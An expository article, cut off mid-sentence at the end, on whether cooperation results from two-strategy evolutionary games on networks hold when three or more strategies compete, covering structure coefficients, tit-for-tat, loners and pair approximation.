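# Do cooperation results from two-strategy network games survive when more strategies compete?

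## What do the two-strategy results on networks say?

Evolutionary game theory studies populations in which members play games with one another and more successful behaviour spreads. A strategy is the rule a player follows. Animals and microbes inherit strategies, people mostly copy them, and the same mathematics describes both. Much of the field concerns cooperation. Helpers give something up, so in the simplest models they lose ground to players who only accept help. Theorists have spent several decades looking for conditions under which this does not happen.

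A network can supply such a condition. If players meet and copy only a few neighbours, cooperators end up beside other cooperators and receive much of the help that cooperators give. This advantage is called network reciprocity. Most of its theory comes from populations with only two strategies, cooperation and defection. Real populations also include individuals who stay out of the game, who punish, or who help only those who helped them, and a result proved for two strategies need not hold for more. Where it might fail depends on what theorists proved and what they assumed.

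### The games

In the donation game, a cooperator gives up an amount c to provide the other player with a larger benefit b. A defector gives up nothing and provides nothing.

| Payoff to | against a cooperator | against a defector |
|---|---|---|
| a cooperator | b − c | −c |
| a defector | b | 0 |

In the donation game, defecting earns c more than cooperating whatever the partner does, but two cooperators earn b − c each and two defectors earn nothing. The game is a special case of the prisoner's dilemma, whose payoffs are conventionally labelled R for mutual cooperation, S for cooperating with a defector, T for defecting against a cooperator, and P for mutual defection. The dilemma requires T > R > P > S.

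The public goods game extends the same conflict to groups. Each cooperator puts c into a pool, which is multiplied by r and shared equally among all G members of the group. With n cooperators, a defector earns rnc/G and a cooperator earns c less. Doebeli and Hauert (2005), in *Models of cooperation based on the Prisoner's Dilemma and the Snowdrift game*, describe a typical laboratory version in which six players hold $10 each and the experimenter triples whatever they put in. If everyone invests everything, each player ends with $30. But an invested dollar returns only 50 cents to its investor, so a player who cares only about money invests nothing.

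The snowdrift game is a milder dilemma. Two drivers are stuck on opposite sides of a snowdrift. Getting home is worth b to each, and clearing the road takes effort c, which they split if both shovel.

| Payoff to | against a cooperator | against a defector |
|---|---|---|
| a cooperator | b − c/2 | b − c |
| a defector | b | 0 |

In the snowdrift game, a driver does better by shoveling if the other driver will not, and by staying in the car if the other driver will. Each strategy therefore does better when it is rare. When any two players are equally likely to meet, the population settles where a share 1 − c/(2b − c) of players cooperate, which is one half when b = 1.5 and c = 1. Everyone would earn more if all cooperated.

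### How strategies spread

The standard description of change is the replicator equation. If strategy i has share x<sub>i</sub> and average payoff f<sub>i</sub>, and f̄ is the average payoff of the whole population, then

dx<sub>i</sub>/dt = x<sub>i</sub>(f<sub>i</sub> − f̄).

Strategies that earn more than the average become more common. In the donation game in a well-mixed population, which has no network structure, a cooperator earns xb − c on average and a defector earns xb, where x is the share of cooperators. The share therefore changes at the rate −cx(1 − x). This rate is negative for every mixture of the two strategies, so cooperators eventually disappear. Evolutionary stability is a related idea that doesn't require an equation for how the shares change. A strategy is evolutionarily stable if a few players with a different strategy cannot spread in a population that uses it. Of the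 two strategies in the donation game, only defection is evolutionarily stable.

The replicator equation assumes an infinite population. In a finite population, chance also affects which strategy spreads, and without mutation one strategy eventually takes over. The fixation probability of cooperators, ρ<sub>C</sub>, is the probability that a single cooperator, placed at random among defectors, leads to a population of only cooperators. If payoffs had no effect, each of the N players would be equally likely to become the ancestor of the whole later population, so ρ<sub>C</sub> would be 1/N. Selection favours cooperators when ρ<sub>C</sub> exceeds 1/N.

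Most exact results also assume weak selection. Fitness is then a constant plus a small number w times the payoff, in the limit as w approaches zero. The biological argument is that any one game has only a small effect on an individual's success. The mathematical appeal is at least as strong, because the game only slightly biases a process otherwise governed by chance, and terms in w² drop out. In a well-mixed population, Hauert, in *Evolutionary Dynamics*, gives ρ<sub>C</sub> as 1/N − (w/2N)(b + (N − 1)c), which is below 1/N however large b is.

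With mutation, players sometimes adopt a random strategy regardless of payoff. No strategy then takes over permanently, so models with mutation need a different measure of success. *Evolutionary dynamics in structured populations* (Nowak, Tarnita and Antal, 2010) uses a strategy's long-run average share of the population. When n strategies compete, selection favours a strategy if its average share exceeds 1/n.

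The results also depend on the update rule, the procedure by which one player's strategy replaces another's. Under death-birth updating, a random player dies and one of its neighbours fills the empty site, with each neighbour's chance proportional to its fitness. In social terms, a random player reconsiders its strategy and copies a neighbour, with a bias towards successful ones. Under pairwise comparison, a random player looks at one random neighbour and is more likely to copy its strategy the further ahead that neighbour is. Under birth-death updating, a player is chosen to reproduce with probability proportional to its fitness, and its offspring replaces a random neighbour. The order of birth and death can decide whether cooperation is possible on a network, although it hardly matters in a well-mixed population.

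### What networks do for cooperators

Wang, Li and Szolnoki (2026), in *The mathematical journey of spatial reciprocity*, trace the subject to computer simulations that Nowak and May published in 1992. Nowak and May put a prisoner's dilemma on a square lattice, where each player played only with the four or eight nearest neighbours. *Evolution of Cooperation in a Heterogeneous Graph* credits this set-up with starting much of the later work. Cooperators survived in compact clusters. Those inside a cluster met only other cooperators, while those at its edge lost to defectors but gained from their cooperating neighbours.

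Clusters protect cooperators only if the benefit of cooperating, b, is large enough relative to its cost, c, and how large depends on how players copy. EvoLudo, an online set of simulations and tutorials, shows a straight stripe of cooperators in a field of defectors. Defectors cannot break a straight front, and the cooperators advance. But they advance unevenly, so the front becomes ragged and defectors get in at the corners. Small clusters split off and wander, and some disappear. With payoffs scaled so that R = 1 and P = 0, and with deterministic copying, EvoLudo estimates that clusters survive when roughly T < S + 5/3, which in the donation game means b > 4c. Noise in the copying shrinks that range. When Hauert simulated a 100 × 100 lattice with four neighbours and a pairwise comparison rule, cooperators died out unless b was about 14 times c.

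A general rule came in 2006. Ohtsuki, Hauert and colleagues (2006), in *A simple rule for the evolution of cooperation on graphs*, studied the donation game under weak selection and death-birth updating, on large networks where every player has the same number of neighbours, the degree k. Selection favours cooperators there if

b/c > k.

Suppose a cooperator and a defector compete for a vacant site next to them both, and each has k − 1 other neighbours. Let q<sub>C|C</sub> be the chance that a neighbour of a cooperator also cooperates, and q<sub>C|D</sub> the chance that a neighbour of a defector does. Leaving out the vacant site's contribution, which is the same for both, the cooperator earns b(k − 1)q<sub>C|C</sub> − ck and the defector earns b(k − 1)q<sub>C|D</sub>. Under weak selection, the local arrangement of players settles long before the overall share of cooperators changes much,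 and it settles where (k − 1)(q<sub>C|C</sub> − q<sub>C|D</sub>) = 1. The cooperator therefore has, on average, exactly one more cooperating neighbour than the defector. That neighbour gives it an extra b, while cooperating costs it ck, so the cooperator earns more than the defector when b/c exceeds k.

The "one more neighbour" comes from pair approximation, a method that tracks pairs of neighbours and ignores larger patterns. According to Wang and colleagues, the method requires an infinite population, the same number of neighbours for every player, and no triangles of mutual neighbours. Few networks meet these conditions. Ohtsuki and colleagues tested the rule in simulations with 100 and 500 players, running each setting a million times. They found that satisfying the rule was necessary for cooperation but not always quite enough. The gap was largest on networks where players had unequal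 numbers of neighbours, averaging ten.

Changing the update rule weakens the result more. If the player who reconsiders may also keep its own strategy, the condition rises to b/c > k + 2. Under birth-death updating, selection does not favour cooperators for any value of b, because the competing cooperator and defector are direct neighbours and the cooperator helps its own rival. Chen, McAvoy and Nowak (2016), in *Fixation Probabilities for Any Configuration of Two Strategies on Regular Graphs*, extended this negative result to every starting arrangement of the two types. Even with only two strategies, then, networks help cooperators only under certain conditions.

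Social networks are also heterogeneous, meaning that some players have more neighbours than others. In a scale-free network, most players have few neighbours and a handful of hubs have very many. Santos and Pacheco simulated social dilemmas on such networks in 2005. *Cooperation Prevails When Individuals Adjust Their Social Ties* describes a significant increase in the overall survival of cooperators on heterogeneous networks under strong selection, in which the payoff from the game determines fitness.

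For weak selection there is now an exact answer for every network. Allen, Lippner and colleagues (2016), in *Evolutionary dynamics on any population structure*, obtained it by running history backwards. Trace the strategies of two players back through the chain of copying, and each line of descent is a random walk on the network; where the walks meet, the two players have a common ancestor. Let t<sub>n</sub> be the expected time to that meeting for players at the two ends of an n-step random walk. A short time means that the two probably share a strategy. The critical ratio under death-birth updating is

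(b/c)* = t<sub>2</sub>/(t<sub>3</sub> − t<sub>1</sub>).

The subscripts count steps between players on the network. Rivals for a vacant site are two steps apart, so a cooperator must earn more than the average player two steps away. The cooperator receives benefits from players one step away, and its rival receives benefits from players three steps from the cooperator. On a large network where every player has k neighbors, the ratio reduces to k, as expected.

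On a star, where every player is tied to one hub, all walks of odd length are equivalent, so t<sub>3</sub> equals t<sub>1</sub> and no benefit is large enough for cooperation to succeed. If two large stars are joined at their hubs, a benefit-to-cost ratio of 5/2 is enough. Allen and colleagues also computed the threshold ratio under weak selection for 1.3 million random networks of 100 to 150 players. Cooperation could succeed on 71 percent of them. In every such case the threshold was above the average degree, which is the threshold the simple rule gives for an even network, although the researchers could build exceptions by hand. These results are hard to reconcile with the scale-free simulations. The benefit of hubs seems to depend on strong selection, where theory is of little help because no efficient general method for arbitrary selection strength can exist unless P = NP, that is, unless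 a large class of problems that computer scientists believe to be hard is in fact easy.

Network structure also doesn't help cooperation in every game. Hauert and Doebeli reported in 2004 that a lattice often lowers cooperation in the snowdrift game. The best reply to a neighbour in this game is to do the opposite, so cooperators form thin filaments instead of compact clusters, and defectors can exploit them along the filaments' long edges. In Hauert's simulations with four neighbours and pairwise comparison, cooperators went extinct once c/(2b − c) passed about 0.68. In a well-mixed population, 32 percent of players would still cooperate at that point. Doebeli and Hauert found that the harm persists across neighbourhood sizes and update rules, but its size varies, and Hauert reports that it almost disappears under death-birth updating.

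### One number for a network

For two strategies and weak selection, a single number captures all that a population structure does. Call the strategies A and B, and let R, S, T and P be the payoffs of A against A, A against B, B against A, and B against B. Nowak and colleagues set out the theorem: A is more abundant than B in the long run if

σR + S > T + σP.

The structure coefficient σ depends on the network, the update rule, the population size and the mutation rate, but not on the payoffs. It sets how much encounters between players with the same strategy count relative to encounters between players with different strategies. In a large well-mixed population, σ = 1. On a large network of degree k, with death-birth updating and rare mutation, σ = (k + 1)/(k − 1).

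Putting the donation game into the inequality recovers the rule of 2006. With R = b − c, S = −c, T = b and P = 0 it becomes σ(b − c) − c > b, or

b/c > (σ + 1)/(σ − 1).

When σ = (k + 1)/(k − 1), σ + 1 equals 2k/(k − 1) and σ − 1 equals 2/(k − 1), so (σ + 1)/(σ − 1) equals k. A ring, where k = 2, has σ = 3. With four neighbours, σ is 5/3. As k grows, σ falls towards 1 and the network's effect fades.

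The same inequality applies to the snowdrift game, where it becomes b/c > 1/σ + 1/2. Cooperators therefore outnumber defectors when b/c exceeds 1.5 in a well-mixed population, and when it exceeds 1.1 on a network with four neighbours. Under weak selection and death-birth updating, the network helps cooperators even in this game, which became known as the counterexample. The harm that Hauert and Doebeli found comes from stronger selection and other ways of copying.

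Everything in the inequality concerns a contest between A and B. With more strategies one σ is in general no longer enough.

### What a third strategy makes possible

The state of a well-mixed population with two strategies is one number, the fraction of cooperators. Under the replicator equation, this fraction rises, falls or stays constant. It can never return to a value it has left, because it would have to pass through some value in both directions, and the equation allows only one direction at each value. So either one strategy displaces the other, the two settle into a mixture, or the starting fraction determines which one wins.

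With three strategies, the population's state can be drawn as a point in a triangle. Everyone uses the same strategy at a corner, two strategies are present along a side, and all three are present in the interior. A strategy's share grows as the point nears its corner. A two-strategy analysis covers the sides but not the interior.

Doebeli and Hauert draw such a triangle for a public goods game in groups of five, with r = 3 and c = 1. The third strategy is the loner, who stays out of the game and collects a fixed income of 1. On the side between cooperators and defectors, the population moves towards defectors. Between defectors and loners it moves towards loners, because a group of defectors earns nothing. Between loners and cooperators it moves towards cooperators, because when most players stay out, the few who take part form small groups in which contributing is worthwhile. This is cyclic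 dominance, as in rock, paper, scissors. None of the three sides contains a mixture, but inside the triangle the population follows closed loops around a resting point at which all three types are present.

Loops of this kind are sensitive to the payoffs. In a rock-paper-scissors game where ties pay nothing, the population spirals in to an equal mix of the three strategies if a win adds more to a player's payoff than a loss subtracts. If a loss subtracts more, the population spirals outwards, coming ever closer to all rock, all paper and all scissors in turn.

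A third strategy can also let defectors invade a population that would otherwise resist them, even if it does the residents no direct harm. Suppose every player cooperates and punishes defectors, and the fines make defection unprofitable. A few defectors cannot spread among these punishers. Now add mild cooperators, second-order free-riders who cooperate but leave punishing to others. Without defectors there is nobody to punish, so punishers and mild cooperators earn the same. Every mix of the two is therefore a resting point, and chance shifts the population from one mix to another. Once mild cooperators are common enough, defectors meet few punishers and spread. Doebeli and Hauert describe this route in a model without reputation, where defectors eventually take over the whole population.

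A test of punishers against defectors alone would have found the cooperative state stable. Szabó and Fáth note in *Evolutionary games on graphs* that with two strategies, evolutionary stability practically coincides with stability under the dynamics. In larger games, checking for equilibria is not enough to predict how a population will evolve.

### Three meanings of "the result survives"

In the donation game on a large network where everyone has k neighbors, with weak selection and death-birth updating, the inequality b/c > k determines whether a lone cooperator has a better than neutral chance of taking over, whether cooperators outnumber defectors in the long run, and whether a population of cooperators resists a few defectors. With more strategies, one of these results can hold without the others, so we need to specify which one we mean when we claim that a result "survives".

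If a two-strategy result survives, that may mean that cooperators are still favoured. With mutation, a strategy is favoured when its share of the population exceeds 1/n, where n is the number of strategies. This threshold drops from a half with two strategies to a fifth with five, so cooperators can be favoured even when most of the population plays other strategies. If punishers and mild cooperators both count as cooperators, one may be favoured and the other not.

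Survival may instead mean that the cooperative state still resists invasion, which depends entirely on which strategies can invade. Punishers can resist defectors, but a strategy that only matches the punishers' payoff is enough to break that resistance.

Or it may mean that the level of cooperation stays high. This level is the share of players who cooperate, averaged over time, whether the population settles, fluctuates or cycles. It can be high even if cooperators are not favoured in the sense of fixation. Under the pairwise comparison rule that Hauert used on the lattice, ρ<sub>C</sub> is always below 1/N, yet cooperators coexist with defectors for arbitrarily long times if the cost is low. The level can also be high without a stable cooperative state. In the game with loners, the first few defectors take over a population of cooperators, but cooperators keep coming back.

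Which meaning a researcher picks depends a good deal on selection strength. Wang and colleagues show the same prisoner's dilemma on the same 100 × 100 lattice at two strengths. Under the weaker selection, the population drifts quickly to a single strategy, so the natural measure is the fixation probability. When selection is ten times stronger, cooperators and defectors persist in shifting patches, so the natural measure is their share of the population. The b/c rule and the exact formula for any network are therefore results about which strategy is favoured, while the lattice clusters, the scale-free networks and the snowdrift filaments are results about the level of cooperation. Adding a strategy may overturn either kind of result without affecting the other.

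## When do pairwise contests decide a contest among many strategies?

Whether selection favours a strategy is the only one of the three meanings of "the result survives" that has a general answer for any number of strategies. That answer requires weak selection. With two strategies, a single structure coefficient, σ, then determines which one selection favours. With three or more, a second coefficient appears, but it drops out when mutation is rare, so the outcome for a strategy depends only on its pairwise contests. Selection can favour a strategy that doesn't win all of them, which can greatly lower the benefit above which selection disfavours defectors.

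### Edges and centre

Tarnita, Wage and Nowak (2011), in *Multiple strategies in structured populations*, proved the theorem. Write a<sub>ij</sub> for the payoff to strategy i against strategy j. Among n strategies, selection favours strategy i if

(1/n) Σ<sub>j</sub> (σ<sub>1</sub>a<sub>ii</sub> + a<sub>ij</sub> − a<sub>ji</sub> − σ<sub>1</sub>a<sub>jj</sub>) + σ<sub>2</sub>(ā<sub>i</sub> − ā) > 0.

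Here ā<sub>i</sub> is the average payoff of strategy i against all n strategies, including itself, and ā is the average of all n² payoffs. If the left side is negative, selection opposes strategy i, and its long-run share is below 1/n.

Each bracket in the sum is the earlier two-strategy inequality with everything moved to one side and σ<sub>1</sub> in place of σ. It measures the margin by which i beats j when only those two are present. With three strategies, these contests lie along the two sides of the triangle that meet at i's corner. The σ<sub>2</sub> term compares i's payoff with the population's average at the centre of the triangle, where all strategies are equally common. The payoffs i's rivals get against each other matter only through the σ<sub>2</sub> term.

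Both coefficients depend on the population structure, the update rule and the mutation rate, but not on the payoffs or on n. A researcher who has computed them for a population can therefore apply them to any pairwise game in that population, with any number of strategies.

The theorem's assumptions are fairly mild. The population is finite, and a player's payoff is the sum or average of its payoffs from pairwise games. A mutant adopts each of the n strategies with equal probability. The update rule distinguishes strategies only by their payoffs, and its probabilities change smoothly as selection strength rises from zero. Death-birth, birth-death and pairwise comparison updating all satisfy these assumptions. Always copying the best-scoring neighbour violates the smoothness assumption, because an arbitrarily small payoff difference then decides who is copied. The theorem therefore does not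 cover the early lattice simulations with deterministic copying.

### Why three strategies are enough

Tarnita, Wage and Nowak's proof consists mostly of counting cases. Without selection, every strategy has an average share of 1/n. Weak selection shifts the share of strategy i by a small amount, which is a weighted sum of all the payoffs a<sub>jl</sub>. Relabelling the strategies must not change the outcome, so the weight on a<sub>jl</sub> can depend only on which of the labels i, j and l coincide. There are five possibilities: all three are the same, all three differ, or only one of the three pairs matches. The sum therefore has at most five distinct weights.

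Shares always add up to one, so the shifts of all n strategies must sum to zero for any payoffs. This requirement removes two of the five numbers. Only the ratios of the remaining three affect the sign of the shift, and those ratios are σ<sub>1</sub> and σ<sub>2</sub>.

A three-strategy game is enough to compute both coefficients, because a pairwise payoff involves two strategies and the strategy whose share we are tracking adds at most a third. The proof shows that the coefficients are the same for any number of strategies n by replacing each strategy with several identical copies. For example, ten copies of each of three strategies make a thirty-strategy game, but the contest is unchanged, so the coefficients for thirty strategies must equal those for three.

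Two strategies, on the other hand, are too few. With n = 2 the inequality collapses to the familiar one with a single coefficient,

σ = (2σ<sub>1</sub> + σ<sub>2</sub>)/(2 + σ<sub>2</sub>).

We can learn only this combination, σ, from studying cooperators and defectors alone. Populations with quite different σ<sub>1</sub> and σ<sub>2</sub> can have the same σ, and their results will then match in every two-strategy game but can differ when there are three strategies.

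Wage notes in *Evolutionary Games on Structured Populations under Weak Selection* that the copying step excludes some reasonable models, such as those in which a mutant must always adopt a strategy different from its parent's. In these models, copying alters the contest because a mutant can switch to another copy of its parent's strategy, which was impossible before. The effect seems limited, though. Mutating with probability u to one of the other n − 1 strategies is the same as mutating with probability un/(n − 1) to any of the n. The coefficients therefore vary with n only because the effective mutation rate does, and the difference vanishes if mutation is rare.

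### Rare and frequent mutation

Antal, Traulsen and colleagues (2008) solved the well-mixed case for large populations in *Mutation—selection equilibrium in games with multiple strategies*. In terms of the later theorem, their answer is σ<sub>1</sub> = 1 and σ<sub>2</sub> = Nu, where N is the population size and u is the probability of mutation per reproduction. Putting these values into the formula for two strategies gives σ = 1 at every mutation rate. Mutation therefore has no effect on which of two strategies selection favours in a well-mixed population, but it can change the whole ranking when there are three.

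Antal and colleagues built a game in which the most common strategy depends on the mutation rate. Against strategies 1, 2 and 3 in turn, strategy 1 earns 1, 0 and 13, strategy 2 earns 0, 4.6 and 8, and strategy 3 earns 0, 7 and 9. Under the replicator equation, the only stable state is one in which everybody plays strategy 1. Under weak selection and rare mutation, strategy 1 is also the most common and strategy 3 the least common. As mutation becomes more frequent, the order changes repeatedly, until strategy 3 is the only one with a share above a third. Simulations with just 30 players matched the formula closely.

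When mutation is rare, σ<sub>2</sub> goes to zero for any population structure. The population nearly always consists of a single strategy. Now and then a mutant appears, and its descendants either die out or take over before the next mutant arrives, so three strategies are almost never present together. The centre of the triangle is simply never visited. All that matters is how easily strategies replace each other in pairs: selection favours strategy i if its average probability of taking over the others exceeds their average probability of taking it over. The condition becomes

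Σ<sub>j</sub> (σa<sub>ii</sub> + a<sub>ij</sub> − a<sub>ji</sub> − σa<sub>jj</sub>) > 0,

with the σ already known from two strategies. Nowak and colleagues had reached the same condition for networks of equal degree in 2010. In this limit every σ that theorists have calculated for two strategies carries over to any number of them.

The theory is less complete when mutation is frequent. In a large well-mixed population, the σ<sub>2</sub> term then outweighs everything else, and selection favours a strategy if ā<sub>i</sub> > ā. Tarnita, Wage and Nowak conjecture that the same happens for a large class of structured populations, but they could not prove it. The reasoning is that if players keep adopting strategies at random, neighbours no longer resemble each other, so the network has almost no effect.

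Between the extremes, the coefficients have to be computed for each network. McAvoy and Wakeley (2020), in *Evaluating the structure-coefficient theorem of evolutionary game theory*, give a method for populations of any fixed structure. For two strategies, it requires the probability that each pair of players has the same strategy, so the number of unknowns grows with the square of the population size. For three or more strategies, most games also require probabilities for triples of players, and the number of unknowns grows with the cube. The exceptions are games like the donation game, in which each payoff is the sum of a part that depends on the player's own strategy and a part that depends on the partner's. McAvoy and Wakeley also found that, even with only two strategies, the mutation rate can determine whether selection favours or opposes a trait on a given network.

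### Cooperators, defectors and tit-for-tat

The repeated donation game is the easiest place to see how much a third strategy can change. Two players meet for m rounds on average, and nobody makes mistakes. One strategy always cooperates, another always defects, and tit-for-tat cooperates in the first round and then copies its partner's previous move. Tit-for-tat is the simplest of many strategies that react to past behaviour. The average payoffs per round are as follows.

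| Payoff to | against always cooperate | against always defect | against tit-for-tat |
|---|---|---|---|
| always cooperate | b − c | −c | b − c |
| always defect | b | 0 | b/m |
| tit-for-tat | b − c | −c/m | b − c |

A defector exploits tit-for-tat once, in the first round, which is worth b/m when averaged over all m rounds.

Take rare mutation, so that only pairwise contests count. The margins by which always defect beats its two rivals are

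(b + c) − σ(b − c) against always cooperate, and

(b + c)/m − σ(b − c) against tit-for-tat.

Selection opposes defectors when the sum of these margins is negative, that is, when 2σ(b − c) > (1 + 1/m)(b + c). Solving for b/c gives

b/c > (2σ + 1 + 1/m)/(2σ − 1 − 1/m).

In a large well-mixed population σ = 1, and the condition becomes b/c > (3m + 1)/(m − 1), as Antal and colleagues found. The threshold falls towards 3 as the number of rounds, m, grows. With unlimited rounds, defectors beat unconditional cooperators by 2c and lose to tit-for-tat by b − c, so the loss outweighs the win once b exceeds 3c. When b/c is under 3, even endless repetition cannot push defectors below a third of the population, because unconditional cooperators keep appearing and defectors easily replace them.

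Now put the players on a large network where everyone has k neighbours, with death-birth updating. With σ = (k + 1)/(k − 1) and unlimited rounds, multiplying the top and bottom of the fraction by k − 1 gives

b/c > [2(k + 1) + (k − 1)]/[2(k + 1) − (k − 1)] = (3k + 1)/(k + 3).

With four neighbours, the threshold is 13/7, or about 1.86, compared with 4 without tit-for-tat. It rises only to about 2.04 if the game lasts seven rounds instead of forever. As the number of neighbours, k, grows, the threshold for the endless game approaches 3, the well-mixed value.

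These figures are for very large networks, but they change little in small ones. *Strategy selection in structured populations* (Tarnita, Ohtsuki and colleagues, 2009) gives σ for any population size as [(k + 1)N − 4k]/[(k − 1)N]. With N = 100 players and k = 4 neighbours each, the threshold with unlimited rounds rises from 1.86 to 1.90, and the threshold without tit-for-tat rises from 4 to 4.26.

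The fall in the threshold from 4 to 1.86 comes from reciprocity, not from having two kinds of cooperator and only one kind of defector. When the game has a single round (m = 1), tit-for-tat never gets to react, so it is just another unconditional cooperator, and the threshold is (σ + 1)/(σ − 1), which again equals k.

The same condition can be worked out for the other strategies. With seven rounds, the critical values of b/c are as follows.

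| What happens above the threshold | Well-mixed population | Network with four neighbours |
|---|---|---|
| Selection favours tit-for-tat | 1.33 | 1.19 |
| Tit-for-tat is more common than always defect | 2.5 | 1.69 |
| Selection opposes always defect | 3.67 | 2.04 |
| Always cooperate is more common than always defect | 6 | 2.5 |
| Selection favours always cooperate | never | 4 |

In the bottom row, the two-strategy result still holds: selection favours unconditional cooperators when b/c > k, with or without tit-for-tat. Unconditional cooperators and tit-for-tat players earn the same against each other and among themselves, so their contest is an exact tie and doesn't affect whether selection favours either strategy. When b/c is between 2.04 and 4, selection opposes both unconditional strategies, and only tit-for-tat has a share above a third. Whether tit-for-tat "helps cooperation" in this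 range depends on whether we count its players as cooperators.

With frequent mutation, the b/c threshold above which selection opposes defectors drops from 3 to 2.5 in a well-mixed population with many rounds, and selection can now also favour unconditional cooperators once b/c exceeds 4. If the conjecture about frequent mutation also holds for the network, the threshold for defectors there would be 2.5 as well. With four neighbours, it would rise from 1.86, so mutation would hurt cooperation, but it would fall on networks where players have more than 13 neighbours.

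### Players who move among sets

For networks, the exact results at intermediate mutation rates are mostly numerical. Tarnita, Wage and Nowak therefore fully analyzed a different kind of structure. In their model, N players belong to M sets, which could be islands, institutions or visible tags. Players interact only within their own set but compete with all other players to reproduce. Offspring inherit their parent's strategy and set, except that they adopt a random strategy with probability u and join a random set with probability v. The results depend on μ = Nu and ν = Nv.

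Cooperation does best when players move between sets at an intermediate rate. If they almost never move, they all end up in one set. If they move constantly, set membership no longer reflects ancestry, and cooperators are no likelier than defectors to meet cooperators. At both extremes the population behaves as if it were well-mixed. Strategy mutation always weakens the effect of the structure. The coefficient σ<sub>2</sub> grows roughly in proportion to μ, and when there are many sets it overtakes σ<sub>1</sub> at about μ = 1 + ν, beyond which the centre of the triangle counts for more than its edges.

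With the three strategies of the repeated game and rare strategy mutation, no number of rounds makes selection oppose defectors without sets if b/c is below 3, the same limit as in the well-mixed calculation. No number of sets does so without repetition if b/c is below 1 + (ν + 3)/(ν(ν + 2)), which is 3.8 at ν = 0.5. So when b/c = 2 and ν = 0.5, selection opposes defectors only if both mechanisms are present. This takes at least seven sets, even with unlimited rounds, and more than seven rounds, even with unlimited sets. At ν = 5 the second limit drops to about 1.23, so at the same b/c, enough sets can make selection oppose defectors without repetition.

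### What a favoured strategy need not be

A favoured strategy need not be common. Under weak selection every strategy's share stays close to 1/n, and a favoured strategy's share is only slightly higher. In the 30-player game that Antal and colleagues simulated, the formula gives the leading strategy an average share of about 34 percent when mutation is rare. This means that the whole population plays that strategy about 34 percent of the time, not that the population is a mixture in which about 34 percent of players use it.

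Selection can also favour a strategy that is unstable or oppose one that is stable. In a well-mixed population with b/c = 4 and 20 rounds, selection opposes defectors. Yet a population of defectors resists small numbers of unconditional cooperators and tit-for-tat players, because cooperating with a defector even once gives a negative payoff. Tit-for-tat is favoured but not stable in this way, because unconditional cooperators earn just as much in a tit-for-tat population and can accumulate by chance. Tarnita, Ohtsuki and colleagues make the same reservation about two strategies, noting that σ determines which is more abundant but that stability and coexistence need a separate analysis.

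The theorem also does not capture cycles. In rock-paper-scissors, each strategy wins one contest and loses the other by the same margin, and all three do equally well at the centre. Each therefore gets a share of exactly one third, whether the population spirals inwards or outwards. A researcher cannot tell from the favoured strategy whether cooperation is steady or keeps collapsing.

A less obvious difficulty is that adding a strategy changes the benchmark 1/n. Antal and colleagues give an example with a prisoner's dilemma in which R = 10, S = 1, T = 11 and P = 2. With two strategies in a well-mixed population, defectors are more common at any mutation rate. Adding loners, who earn nothing and give nothing to anyone they meet, puts cooperators ahead of defectors when mutation is rare, even though loners are worse off than both other types. Cooperators lose to defectors by 2 but beat loners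 by 10, while defectors beat loners by only 2. The totals are therefore 8 for cooperators, 4 for defectors and −12 for loners.

Cooperators are now the most common strategy, although defectors are ahead again when μ exceeds 2, where cooperators still have more than a third. Selection also "favours" defectors, whose share exceeds a third at every mutation rate. Adding one bad strategy has lifted both of the others above that benchmark. A report that selection favours cooperators in this game is therefore weak evidence until we also know the defectors' share.

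The list of strategies also determines which mutants appear and how often. On the network with four neighbours and unlimited rounds, selection opposes defectors when b/c exceeds 1.86. Listing tit-for-tat twice, under two names, lowers this threshold to 1.5, while listing unconditional cooperation twice instead raises it to 2.33. Antal and colleagues use this duplication to represent mutation that produces some strategies more often than others. The 1.86 threshold therefore depends on the assumption that people or animals arrive at tit-for-tat exactly as often as at unconditional cooperation, and there is no obvious reason why they should.

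These results all assume weak selection. *Extrapolating Weak Selection in Evolutionary Games* (Wu, García and colleagues, 2013) found that in random games with eight or more strategies, the ranking of strategies almost certainly changes at some higher selection strength.

### Contests in groups

Two coefficients are enough only when payoffs come from pairwise games, but some group games can be broken down into pairs. In the public goods game, one member's contribution of c adds rc/G to every other member's payoff, whatever the rest of the group does. McAvoy and Hauert (2015) explain in *Structure coefficients and strategy selection in multiplayer games* that a player's payoff in a well-mixed population is then a sum of separate payoffs from each partner, so the pairwise theorem applies however large the group is.

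Small changes to the game remove this property. If the group's return depends on the geometric mean of contributions instead of their sum, one member who gives nothing reduces everyone's return to zero, and no set of pairwise payoffs can reproduce that. Pairwise payoffs also can't reproduce the public goods game with loners, because the pool is shared among the players who take part, so the value of one member's contribution depends on what all the others chose.

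For games that cannot be reduced, the number of coefficients grows with the size of the group. Wu and colleagues showed in 2013 that with two strategies the growth is linear. A ring, where each player forms a group of three with both neighbours, is a simple example. Let a<sub>j</sub> and b<sub>j</sub> be the payoffs to an A player and a B player whose group contains j other A players. According to *Evolutionary Games of Multiplayer Cooperation on Graphs*, A prevails on a large ring if

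a<sub>1</sub> + a<sub>2</sub> > b<sub>0</sub> + b<sub>1</sub>.

These are the payoffs of players near the boundary between a block of A players and a block of B players. The payoff a<sub>0</sub>, to an A player among two B players, has no weight. In the donation game with benefit b and cost c, the inequality reduces to b/c > 2, the usual rule for two neighbours.

The number of coefficients grows faster when there are more strategies. McAvoy and Hauert show that for groups of d players and n strategies, it grows like d<sup>n−1</sup>, which means with the square of the group size for three strategies and with its cube for four. Mutation also has more complicated effects. In *Strategy abundance in evolutionary many-player games with multiple strategies* (2011), Gokhale and Traulsen studied three-player games in a well-mixed population. Their condition has one term for rare mutation, one for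 frequent mutation, and a third that matters most in between, so the results at the two extremes no longer determine the result at intermediate rates. For networks, there was no analytical treatment of group games with many strategies until *Evolutionary dynamics of any multiplayer game on regular graphs* (2024), and it requires every player to have the same number of neighbours.

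## How does a network change the stability of a mixture of strategies?

Structure coefficients identify the strategies with above-average shares over a very long time. Whether a mixture of strategies lasts depends on how the shares change from moment to moment, which the replicator equation describes for a well-mixed population. Ohtsuki and Nowak (2006), in *The Replicator Equation on Graphs*, derived a version for networks where every player has the same number of neighbours, k. Their version adds a correction to each payoff. With two strategies, the correction can create, move or remove a mixture, but it cannot make a stable mixture unstable. With three or more strategies, it can also change a mixture's stability.

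### From neighbours to shares

An exact description of a population on a network lists every player's strategy, which is too much to handle. Pair approximation keeps only two kinds of quantity: the share x<sub>i</sub> of players who use strategy i, and the chance q<sub>j|i</sub> that a neighbour of an i-player uses strategy j. We ignore everything beyond pairs by assuming that, once we know a player's strategy, one neighbour's strategy gives no further information about another's.

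Under weak selection, these quantities change at very different speeds. Players copy their neighbours even when payoffs have no effect, and each act of copying creates a new pair of neighbours with the same strategy. The pairs therefore respond quickly. The shares drift in a particular direction only because of payoff differences, at a rate proportional to the selection strength w. By the time the shares have noticeably moved, the pairs have long since settled at

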